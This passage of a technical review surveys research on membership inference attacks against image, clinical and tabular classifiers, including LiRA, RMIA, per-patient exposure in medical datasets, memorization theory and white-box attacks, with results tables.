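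RMIA queries the target only once about the candidate, but it also needs thousands of queries about population records. In the experiments, these records were not in the target's training data, so an outsider would have to obtain fresh data. Using more than 2,500 records helped little. The attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.59 with 25 records, 0.68 with 2,500 and 0.69 with 25,000.

The table compares the attacks in that 2023 study when each made a single query to the target, on the candidate itself. The targets were ten CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on 25,000 images, with 99.9% training accuracy and 92.4% test accuracy.

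| Attack | Reference models | AUC | True positive rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 0 | 0.58 | 0.01% |
| LiRA, offline | 127 | 0.56 | 0.46% |
| LiRA, full | 254 | 0.69 | 1.78% |
| RMIA, offline | 127 | 0.69 | 2.42% |
| RMIA, full | 254 | 0.69 | 2.26% |

With hundreds of models of both kinds, RMIA and LiRA reach the same AUC. With a single reference model and 18 queries, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.53 for LiRA and 0.58 for the global threshold, which uses no reference models. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 0.87, 0.69 and 0.76, so LiRA again did worse than the global threshold.

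However, AUC hides how much worse RMIA does with few reference models. On CIFAR-10, again with 18 queries, its true positive rate at 0.01% false positives was 1.2% with one reference model, 2.9% with four and 4.2% with 127. An attacker who wants to be certain about a few people therefore gains a lot from more reference models, although one can be enough to be right on average. Jebreel and Sánchez, citing other comparisons, say that LiRA is stronger than RMIA with more than 128 reference models, so it isn't settled which attack is strongest with that many.

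### How LiRA did in 2021

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Carlini and colleagues ran two attacks on the same networks. LiRA used 256 reference models and 18 queries per picture, and a global threshold attack used one query.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Global threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |
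| CIFAR-100 | Global threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Training hundreds of reference models added only four or five percentage points of accuracy. An attacker with one loss value and a threshold already had most of the advantage over a coin flip. The reference models made the attacker more confident about particular pictures. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, likewise single out the use of a separate threshold for each record as the step that greatly improved on the early attacks.

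### More examples per class

All of these networks were trained from scratch. Developers with little data usually take a network that someone else trained on a large public dataset and fine-tune it on their own records. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) studies how the risk changes with S, the number of training examples per class.

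Their theory uses a learner closely related to the averaging classifier. The learner averages the S training examples of each class and scores a new record by its dot product with each class average.

As before, training on a record shifts its score, and retraining on other data makes that score vary. For a record x in a class with true centre m, the shift is x·(x − m)/S and the standard deviation between retrainings is √(xᵀΣx / S), where the matrix Σ describes how the examples spread around m. Dividing the size of the shift by the standard deviation gives a separation of |x·(x − m)| / √(S · xᵀΣx), which shrinks as 1/√S.

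When S is large, the result for a fixed false positive rate is

TPR − FPR ≈ φ₀(z) · separation,

where φ₀ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the point it exceeds with a probability equal to the false positive rate. On a logarithmic scale, the difference falls in a straight line with a slope of −½ as S grows.

If the spread is the same in all d directions and the class centre is short compared with the noise, both x·(x − m) and xᵀΣx are close to d, and the separation becomes √(d/S). This is the √(d/n) rule with examples per class in place of all training records. The best attacker's advantage is the difference at z = 0, about 0.4 times the separation. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09 and φ₀(z) is only 0.0034, so the difference is much smaller. Both shrink at the same rate, falling to a tenth with a hundred times as many examples per class.

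Tobaben and colleagues then tested this on a vision transformer, an image network pretrained on a large public set of labelled pictures. They trained only a new last layer on each of several smaller datasets and attacked it with LiRA, using 256 reference models. A linear fit on the logarithmic scale, based on the numbers of examples and classes, explained 93% of the variation at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The fitted slope for examples per class was about −0.5 at the higher false positive rates, as the theory predicts. More classes increased the risk, though less regularly.

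As the amount of data grew, vulnerability fell much more slowly for the most exposed records. On a two-class dataset, the team measured the true positive rate for each record separately. The slopes were −0.56, −0.57 and −0.48 at three high quantiles of vulnerability, but −0.27 for the single most vulnerable record. Halving the excess true positive rate takes 4 times as much data at a slope of −0.5, but about 13 times as much at −0.27.

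The team extrapolated to estimate how many examples per class would hold LiRA to the success rate that a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 would permit. Averaged over records, the estimate is about 19,000 per class at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed record, it is about 7 million, even at a much looser false positive rate of 10%. These estimates compare one attack with a limit on all attacks, and the 7 million figure lies far beyond the range of the data. Still, they show that a developer with a few hundred examples per class can't count on even the average record being protected.

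The line also predicted the risk of models built on a different pretrained network fairly well, but it underestimated the risk for the networks that Carlini and colleagues trained from scratch. Their attacks used extra queries, which explains some of the difference. The power law may also not hold for these networks. It requires the effect of one record to shrink towards zero relative to the variation between retrainings, and this may not happen in a large network trained from scratch, which can memorize a record however many others it is trained on.

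### What remains after regularization

Before LiRA, some researchers argued that these attacks looked better than they were. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, Rezaei and Liu (2021) found that ordinarily trained deep networks behave much the same on training records as on others, so the attacks of the time wrongly labelled many non-members as members. LiRA partly addresses this problem by comparing the model's output on a record with the output expected for that record. Jebreel and Sánchez asked whether LiRA still works when the developer trains the target model as a careful practitioner would.

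Each setting used 256 networks, and each network served in turn as the target, with the others as reference models. The baseline used the original LiRA recipe, which already includes some protection against overfitting. The regularized version added stronger image augmentation, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and in some cases a larger penalty on the weights. The pretrained version also started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. The attacker used 18 queries for images and one for shopping records.

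| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC, global threshold | AUC, LiRA | LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 6.3 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized | 94.1% | 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 27.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 15.8% |
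| CIFAR-100 | Regularized | 68.2% | 11.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized, pretrained | 83.6% | 9.2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 98.7% | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Regularized, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| Shopping, 100 types | Baseline | 94.9% | 4.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 4.5% |
| Shopping, 100 types | Regularized | 93.2% | 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.8% |

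The global threshold found between 0.10% and 0.16% of the members in every row, about what random guessing would find. If members' and non-members' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 would mean about 65% accuracy, 0.57 about 55% and 0.52 about 51%. By this estimate, a strong attack with 256 reference models and 18 queries is barely more accurate than a coin flip on the traffic signs.

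The only one-query results are on the shopping data, where the attack keeps a clear advantage even after regularization. The target model has a train-test accuracy gap of 3.5 points, so the gap attack would be right about 52% of the time. The stronger attack's AUC of 0.63 suggests an accuracy closer to 59%.

The accuracy gap doesn't track these changes well. On CIFAR-10, regularization lowered the gap by less than two points but cut LiRA's true positive rate by almost three quarters. The ratio of test loss to training loss fell much more, from 71 to 1.9. Across 41 training configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA did better when this ratio was higher, and they suggest it as a warning sign that developers can check without running an attack. A very low ratio can also mean that the model has learned little, so developers need to check the loss as well.

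Even the higher figures may be a little too high, because drawing every training set from one fixed pool makes retrained models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. Jälkö and colleagues show that when each set is half of the pool, the measured variance due to the choice of data is about half its true value. If no other randomness mattered, the separation would be 1.41 times too large, and a true AUC of 0.60 would appear as 0.64. Random starting weights and random training order add variation that this effect does not reduce, so the real inflation is smaller.

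### Precision for an outsider

When the target has 25,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.001% allows 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none. A researcher who sets the threshold using the target's own scores must therefore place it above every non-member's score, which guarantees that every record the attack flags is a member. An attacker can't set the threshold this way because they don't know which records are non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez instead computed the threshold for each reference model and gave the attacker the median.

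The table shows the average precision this achieved on CIFAR-10 for two versions of LiRA, one that estimates a separate variance for each record and one that uses a single shared variance.

| Training | Variance | Members found | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Separate | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Baseline | Shared | 2.91% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Regularized | Separate | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
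| Regularized | Shared | 0.64% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Regularized, pretrained | Separate | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Regularized, pretrained | Shared | 0.08% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

Using the borrowed threshold barely hurts the attack against the overfitted baseline. The threshold fits the regularized networks less well, because networks with similar accuracy can have quite different extreme scores. The version with separate variances had an average false positive rate of 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and the rate varied greatly between targets.

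The version with a shared variance did clearly better on the same networks, so part of the loss of precision comes from the other version's way of estimating the curves, and an attacker can choose the better method. The shared-variance version also reaches 95% precision when 10% of the examples tested are members, which Jebreel and colleagues require of a serious attack, but it finds fewer than one member in a hundred.

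The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues also requires that the target's accuracy gap be at most 10 points and that its test accuracy be within 5% of the best known result for the task. The attack must take little enough computation for a plausible attacker to run, and they consider it disproportionate if it takes as much as training the target. They conclude that existing attacks do not meet all the conditions together, and that developers who rely on these attacks may sacrifice accuracy for protection they don't need.

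The first two conditions seem reasonable for judging commercial models, though many organizations deploy models well short of the best known result. The condition on compute is harder to defend as a general rule. Jebreel and Sánchez took about 29 hours to train 256 networks on CIFAR-10, against 7 minutes for one. That is a large multiple, but each network trains quickly, and an attacker can use the same 256 networks for all candidates. The condition matters much more for a model that cost millions to train.

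### The case for measuring at low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2021, so they do not respond directly to the 2026 papers. Their main argument is that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes a few people in a sensitive dataset, even if it fails on everyone else. An attack that finds 0.64% of 25,000 members exposes about 160 people. Averages can also hide records that are much easier to identify. Jälkö and colleagues report that Aerni and colleagues found individual records with a true positive rate of 99.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the average true positive rate over records was 4%.

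Much of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the same attack. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger could prove that a particular patient was in a training set should set thresholds without the target's membership labels and assume that members are rare. A developer who wants to know how much the model leaks already has those labels and can use them to set thresholds that measure how separable the scores are. The developer should not rely on outsiders having difficulty finding the right threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that LiRA remains useful for measuring leakage in this way.

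They also object that LiRA identifies different records as training data when the whole experiment is repeated. They ran it twelve times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds, and for each run listed the pictures that the attack identified as training data for at least one target model at a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%. Any two lists had about half of their combined pictures in common, but of the 4,833 pictures that appeared on at least one list, only 367 appeared on all twelve.

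Chance would produce some of this instability. Suppose that an attack has a 0.5% chance of detecting a certain picture in each model trained on it. With 128 such models in every repetition, the picture would make the list about 47% of the time, and would be on all twelve lists about once in 8,000 tries. The ranking of pictures by vulnerability was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. The instability is a good reason not to protect only the pictures that one audit lists. But it is little evidence about whether a particular accusation against a deployed model is correct, and Jebreel and Sánchez say that it does not imply the absence of risk for such a model.

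Their advice to regularize and use pretrained networks is sound, since doing both on CIFAR-10 made the target more accurate and harder to attack. How well this protects people depends on the amount of data. The pretrained networks had 2,500 training pictures per class on CIFAR-10 and 250 on CIFAR-100. With the shared-variance version of LiRA, the excess of the true positive rate over the false positive rate was 2.9 times as high on CIFAR-100, close to the factor of 3.2 expected from a slope of −½. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the match may be partly luck. Jebreel and Sánchez name scarce data, uneven classes and changes in the population over time as conditions under which the protection may fail. A hospital with a few hundred cases of a rare disease would have both scarce data and uneven classes.

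## Which records are exposed when the average is at chance?

An attack with close to 50% accuracy overall can still recognize a few records every time, as the two hypothetical attacks of Carlini and colleagues showed. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, investigated whether this happens with clinical data. They trained 200 target models on each of seven datasets and measured the attack's success separately for each patient.

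| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the retina | 28,542 | Healthy, or one of six eye conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 photographs of skin | Unknown | No tumour, benign or malignant |
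| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Types of heart condition |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The team trained each model on the records of a random half of the patients. The networks were small, with about 1.5 million parameters. The team took several precautions against overfitting and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. Diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results, so the models were not poorly trained.

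### The AUC of a single record

Knolle and colleagues compute a record-level AUC, the probability that a model trained on a given record gives it a higher confidence than a model not trained on it. The usual AUC instead compares different records under one target model.

With 200 models, every record has 100 of each kind. As in LiRA, the team converts each model's probability to log-odds and fits one bell curve to the 100 "with" values and another to the 100 "without" values. The difference between two independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, with the variances added together, so the probability that this difference is positive is

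record-level AUC = Φ((μ_with − μ_without) / √(σ_with² + σ_without²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two curves. The hard picture in the LiRA example had curves centred on 0 and 4 with standard deviations of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.998. The easy picture, with centres at 6 and 6.5, gets 0.64.

A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, since recognizing one X-ray is enough to show that the patient was in the training set. The team used the single-query attack only on the electrocardiograms and the emergency records. For the five image datasets, whose models were trained on randomly altered images, the team averaged the target model's predictions on 16 altered copies of each image.

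### A few patients far above the average

On every dataset, the ordinary ROC curve, averaged over ten target models with 190 reference models each, stayed close to random guessing. But every dataset had a small group of patients with much higher scores, and for some patients the attack was almost perfect.

These results are compatible because a small group barely changes an average. If an attacker recognizes one record in a thousand perfectly and learns nothing about the others, the usual measure, AUC, is 0.501. Even the stricter measure, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%, is only 0.11%. That is eleven times the rate for random guessing, but the leak could easily look negligible. Knolle and colleagues therefore ask auditors to report results for each patient, or for each record if the data don't identify patients.

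They count an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.95 means that their centres are 2.3 standard deviations apart and the attacker is right 88% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would recognize such a record in only 22% of the models trained on it. So an AUC of 0.95 is a serious exposure but isn't proof of membership, especially if few of the attacker's candidates are members.

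The attacker doesn't always need the full record. The team blanked out everything in the emergency records except age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. They also reduced the electrocardiograms from twelve leads to one. The attack generally weakened, but some patients still had high scores.

Larger networks exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, the share of records with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose as follows.

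| Network | Image size (pixels) | Share at 0.95 or above | Approximate number of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| The same transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

Diagnostic performance also improved along this series. Knolle and colleagues describe the trend as an effect of model capacity, but the hundredfold jump in the last row came from giving the same transformer design larger images. They also reused the training settings they had found for the small network, and the large ones might leak less with their own settings. Jebreel and Sánchez found that pretrained networks were harder to attack on average, but the most exposed network in Knolle and colleagues' study was a transformer pretrained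 on 14 million natural images, so pretraining alone does not guarantee protection.

### Could luck produce the extreme scores?

Each patient's highest score tends to be high partly by luck, because it is the largest of many noisy numbers. Even if training on a record has no effect, its measured AUC varies around 0.5. The difference between two averages of 100 log-odds values has a standard deviation of 0.14, in units of the spread between models. The formula divides this difference by √2, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. Near 0.5, the AUC changes by about 0.4 for each unit of the result, so its standard error is about 0.04.

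Women in the mammography dataset have about 19 images each. If none of a woman's images affected the models, and the errors in the images' scores were independent, her highest score would still average about 0.57. A patient score of 0.55 or 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that her images affected the models. Among all 418,007 emergency records, luck alone would produce a highest score of about 0.68. Luck can't explain a score of 0.95, which is 11 standard errors above 0.5.

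The skin photographs avoid this problem for another reason. That dataset doesn't record which photographs belong to the same patient, so the team treated each as a separate patient and took no maximum. If anything, treating them separately makes the exposure look smaller. When the team split other datasets by record instead of by patient in early experiments, the attack looked weaker against patients with several similar records, which makes sense because a model that hasn't trained on one photograph of a mole may well have trained on another.

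More seriously, every training set was half of one fixed pool. Jälkö and colleagues showed that this can make the separation look up to 1.41 times too large. With the full correction, a measured AUC of 0.95 would fall to 0.88. Other randomness in training makes the effect smaller, so the right figure probably lies between 0.88 and 0.95. The correction matters little for the most exposed records, where a measured AUC of 0.999 would fall only to 0.986.

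Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, applied the full correction and still found records whose membership an attacker could guess correctly almost every time. Their targets, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, are neural networks pretrained on simulated tables. Instead of training on a hospital's data, these networks take the whole labelled table as input for every prediction, and a member is a row of that table. The team drew 4,000 random tables, each with half of the 1,014 rows of a maternal health dataset, so the scores were much less noisy than with 200 models. For the most exposed row, even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack's accuracy was close to 100%. However, these networks receive the sensitive rows with every prediction, so they may well be easier targets than a network that has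 only trained on the data.

### Two public chest X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public models from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, which come from different American hospitals. They used the offline version of RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third dataset, PadChest, so the attack required no training. They queried the target once for each candidate and used its predictions on 500 other candidates, whether members or not, as the population records that RMIA needs.

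The candidates were 25,000 X-rays from each hospital, with those from the target model's own hospital as members and the rest as non-members. The AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model, equivalent to accuracies of about 58% and 61% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

It is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from detecting membership. A model trained at one hospital probably does better on all of that hospital's X-rays, including those it never trained on, and an attack could exploit this without recognizing any particular picture. The attack does depend on the model, because if it only sorted X-rays by hospital, the two AUCs would add up to 1 (the members of one test are the non-members of the other), and they add up to 1.26. But testing whether it recognizes individual X-rays would require X-rays from the target's hospital that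 the target never trained on, and the experiment had none. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the members and non-members came from different hospitals, and rightly say that a real attacker would face the same mismatch, but such an attacker may learn only which hospital took the X-ray.

### Unequal risk between groups

To find out who the exposed people are, the team compared the make-up of the 1% of records with the highest AUC to that of the whole dataset.

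| Dataset | Group | Frequency in the top 1%, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Patients insured by Medicaid | 2.3 times |
| Emergency records | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency records | Patients with a cancer diagnosis | 1.2 times |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of malignancy | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
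| Mammograms | Benign findings | 1.6 times |

If records reached the top 1% only by chance, every group would appear there roughly in proportion to its size, so these differences are further evidence that the high scores are real.

The mammography models were trained to predict breast density, without information about which women had suspicious findings. Images with suspicious findings were still greatly overrepresented among the most exposed records, perhaps because they look unusual. Very dense and very fatty breasts are also the rarer classes in the prediction task, and Tobaben and colleagues found that vulnerability rises as the number of examples per class falls.

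Most of the strongly overrepresented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but across all the comparisons, group size correlated only weakly to moderately with overrepresentation, so size is at best part of the explanation. Differences in breast density probably confound the comparisons of racial groups in the mammograms. The significance tests also assume that records are independent, although one woman can contribute many similar mammograms, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The top 1% is ranked within each dataset, so a group can be overrepresented there even if few of its members have an AUC near 0.95.

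### Memorizing rare examples

Research on why networks memorize offers an explanation for these patterns. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define how far a training algorithm memorizes a record as

P(correct prediction if the record is in the training set) − P(correct prediction if it is not).

This is the advantage of the gap attack on that one record. The value is near 0 if the other training records are enough for the model to predict the record's label, and near 1 if the model predicts that label correctly only after training on the record.

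Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of several standard image collections. They used the networks to estimate how much training on each picture raises the probability that a network labels it correctly. In ImageNet, the increase was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the pictures. Pictures with values near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

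The theory they were testing comes from Feldman's earlier paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). It assumes that a population consists of many small subgroups, some so rare that only one example reaches the training set. The learner can't tell whether such an example comes from a rare subgroup or is mislabelled. If it doesn't fit these examples, it will fail on every future case from the rare subgroups. Fitting them all means memorizing the errors too, but the learner does better overall when the rare subgroups together make up a large enough share of the population.

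The experiments support this, though the effect on overall accuracy is small. Removing the memorized 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. Better evidence comes from pairs in which one training picture strongly affected the prediction on one test picture. On CIFAR-100, removing the training pictures in such pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test pictures from 72% to 45%, and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, an accident of data collection, but most were only similar.

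For a hospital, fitting the record of the only patient with a rare presentation may help the next patient who has it, but it also makes the first one recognizable. Knolle and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, though their results are more mixed. On CheXpert, exposure grew with network size, but the transformers diagnosed worse than the convolutional networks, so the extra exposure brought no benefit there. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. The theory requires only that the model get the rare example right, so the extra leakage that Tan and colleagues saw after the test error had flattened is avoidable.

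### Distance and error

For least-squares regression, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* gives a formula for how much one record leaks. With n training records and d Gaussian features, the expected gap between the record's squared error as a non-member and as a member is approximately

2 · ε² · D² / (n − d).

Here D² is the record's squared Mahalanobis distance from the population mean, and it averages d over the population. It is a population version of the leverage h, which determined how much training on a record shrinks its error. The residual ε is the difference between the record's label and what the true relationship predicts.

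The separation between members and non-members follows from the same analysis.

1. Training on the record shrinks its error by a fraction of about D²/(n − d), so the error moves by |ε| · D²/(n − d).
2. When the model retrains on other data, its prediction for the record varies with a standard deviation of σ · √(D²/(n − d)), where σ is the noise in the labels.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

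s ≈ (|ε|/σ) · √(D²/(n − d)).

For a typical record with ε = σ, this is close to the √(d/n) rule. With 100 features and 10,100 training records, s is 0.1 and a calibrated attacker is right 52% of the time. A record twice as far from the mean has s = 0.2. If its label is also three standard deviations away from the prediction, s is 0.6 and the attacker is right a little over 60% of the time. Because s depends on distance multiplied by error, the most exposed records are both unusual and badly predicted. In the averaging classifier only distance mattered, because every record had the same weight.

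Exact formulas stop there, but the last layer of most networks is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. The paper therefore scores each record using the last layer of a single trained network. For two classes, the score is

(1 − p)/p · h/(1 − h),

where p is the probability of the correct class and h is the record's leverage among the last-layer features, weighted by how uncertain the model is about each record. No retraining is needed. Scoring all the records is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 reference models that LiRA would use.

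To test the score, the team used LiRA to find the 1% of records that are easiest to attack. They then checked how many of these were among the 5% of records with the highest scores. Random selection would find 5% of them.

| Data and model | Found by training loss alone | Found by leverage and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cell images, new last layer on a pretrained network | 74% | 90% |
| California house prices, small network | 52% | 75% |
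| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% |
| Film review sentiment, fully fine-tuned language model | 28% | 29% |
| Film review sentiment, new last layer only | 11% | 8% |

The score usually beats the loss, but on CIFAR-100 it misses almost two thirds of the most exposed pictures. An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests why. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. They found 38 pictures with a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, so a score that examines only the last layer can miss it. The score also tracks RMIA less closely than LiRA, especially for regression.

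Unusual features may not always identify the exposed records. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) examined leakage from synthetic text generated from private records. It also found that average AUC hid a concentration of risk in a few records, but a record's attributes alone were a poor predictor of whether it was one of them. It recommends auditing each release instead of keeping a list of high-risk records.

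*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* warns that deleting the exposed records before training often exposes records that were safe before. Earlier research named this the "privacy onion effect".

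## Do more queries, or the model's weights, tell the attacker more?

A single-query attacker may do badly because one output reveals only part of what the model has retained about a record, or because the model has retained very little. The averaging classifier can show both cases. If all its features vary equally, a calibrated attacker who sees every weight and one who sees only the margin on the record both have a separation of about √(d/n). More access would not help in this case, because the weights themselves hold only that much evidence about the record.

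Access matters when the features vary unequally. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 features had ten times the spread of the rest, a calibrated attacker was right 54% of the time from the margin and 69% from the full weights. The attacker can also reach 69% with one query if the model accepts any input and returns its score. To do this, they divide each feature of the record by its variance and send the result. The score is then the same reweighted sum that they would have computed from the weights.

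For neural networks nobody can do this calculation exactly, and researchers disagree about how much the weights add.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Researchers call an attack black-box if it uses only the model's outputs and white-box if it uses the weights. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that white-box attacks have no advantage if the random training process follows a particular distribution. They assume that the probability density of ending up with weights w is proportional to

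e^(−(total training loss at w) / T),

where the temperature T sets how random training is. Weights with a lower training loss are more likely, and any two sets of weights with the same training loss are equally likely.

1. Fix the rest of the training set, and let q(w) be the density of the weights after training on it alone.
2. Adding the record adds its own loss ℓ(w) to the total, which multiplies the density by e^(−ℓ(w)/T). To make the probabilities add up to 1 again, we divide by the average of e^(−ℓ/T) over models trained without the record.
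3. The best attack uses the ratio of the density with the record to the density without it. In this ratio q(w) cancels, which leaves

likelihood ratio = e^(−ℓ(w)/T) / (average of e^(−ℓ/T) over models trained without the record).

The target's weights now matter only through the target's loss on the record, which the attacker can get with one query. The attacker estimates the denominator from reference models, so the best attack is calibrated.

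With T = 1 and cross-entropy loss, e^(−ℓ) is the probability of the correct class. The hard picture in the LiRA example had a probability of 0.95 under the target and an average of 0.50 under the models trained without it. The ratio is therefore 1.9, which raises a 50% probability of membership to 66%. If the same models came from less random training, with T = 0.1, the formula would use the tenth power of each probability. This is 0.60 for the target and averages about 0.029 for the models trained without the picture, whose log-odds follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio would then be about 21, so the same predictions would be much stronger evidence of membership.

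The cancellation in the third step requires a fixed set of other records. An attacker who doesn't know them has to average over possible training sets, and the weights may show which sets are more likely. So even under the assumption, the weights could help such an attacker choose the threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues present their conclusion as asymptotic.

They also tried an attack that uses weights, on logistic regressions that distinguish trucks from boats. It compares the target's weights with those of a model trained on other data, and checks whether they differ in the direction that training on the candidate would have moved them. In their smallest setting, the attack was 57.0% accurate, against 54.4% for a global threshold on the loss. In their largest, it was 51.8% accurate, against 51.0%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its best attack sets a separate threshold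 for each record, and they did not include such an attack in this comparison. The weight comparison also fails for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

One loss value can be enough to infer membership when the model has memorized a lot of its training data. An attack that applied the same loss threshold to every image was 90.4% accurate against a ResNet-101 network trained without augmentation on half of ImageNet, about 600,000 images. When training included random mirroring and cropping, the attack's accuracy fell to 68.0%.

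### Where the assumption fails

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of records. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that the assumed distribution belongs to a different procedure, which adds specially designed noise and shrinks the step size to zero. By contrast, SGD takes steps of finite size, and its noise comes from the random choice of batch.

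The difference matters near a minimum of the training loss, where the loss surface is roughly bowl-shaped. Under the assumed distribution, the weights vary least in the directions where the bowl is steepest. But batch noise is largest in those same directions. If the steps are small and there is no penalty on the weights, the two effects cancel, and the weights scatter about equally in every direction. Their probability then depends on their distance from the minimum, which can differ between two sets of weights with the same loss.

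Let w₀ be the minimum without the record and w₁ the minimum with it. In this simplified case, the theory of Suri and colleagues gives

log likelihood ratio ≈ c · (|w − w₀|² − |w − w₁|²),

where c grows with the batch size and shrinks with the step size and the remaining loss. The record looks like a member if the target's weights are closer to w₁. To estimate these distances, the attacker needs the gradients of the loss and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction. Both depend on the weights.

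The proof assumes that training has settled near a minimum with a loss above zero, and that removing the record leaves the curvature and the minimum loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold for large training sets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the most exposed records. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much worse an attack does when it uses only the loss.

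### What attackers have gained from the weights

*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) proposed a white-box attack based on features that predict the label only in the training set. One of the paper's face recognition networks was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background, and it relied on the background to recognize him. Such reliance can reveal membership even when the prediction is correct. The attack compares the target's reliance on each feature with that of models trained on other data, then combines the evidence from all the network's layers.

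On a digit classifier with an accuracy gap of 1.1 points, the attack was right 57.5% of the time, and both the gap attack and the reference-model attack of Shokri and colleagues were right 50.6% of the time. A second version with a stricter threshold reached a precision of at least 75%. On CIFAR-100, the best white-box attack was 87.2% accurate and the reference-model attack 84.7%, while on census data the reference-model attack was slightly better. LiRA did not yet exist, so these results do not show whether a calibrated black-box attack would have done as well.

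Suri and colleagues compared their white-box inverse Hessian attack with LiRA. They used small networks because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. LiRA used 127 reference models, while the inverse Hessian attack used none.

| Data | AUC, global threshold | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse Hessian | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, LiRA | The same, inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
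| Shopping, 100 types | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Digits, odd or even | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
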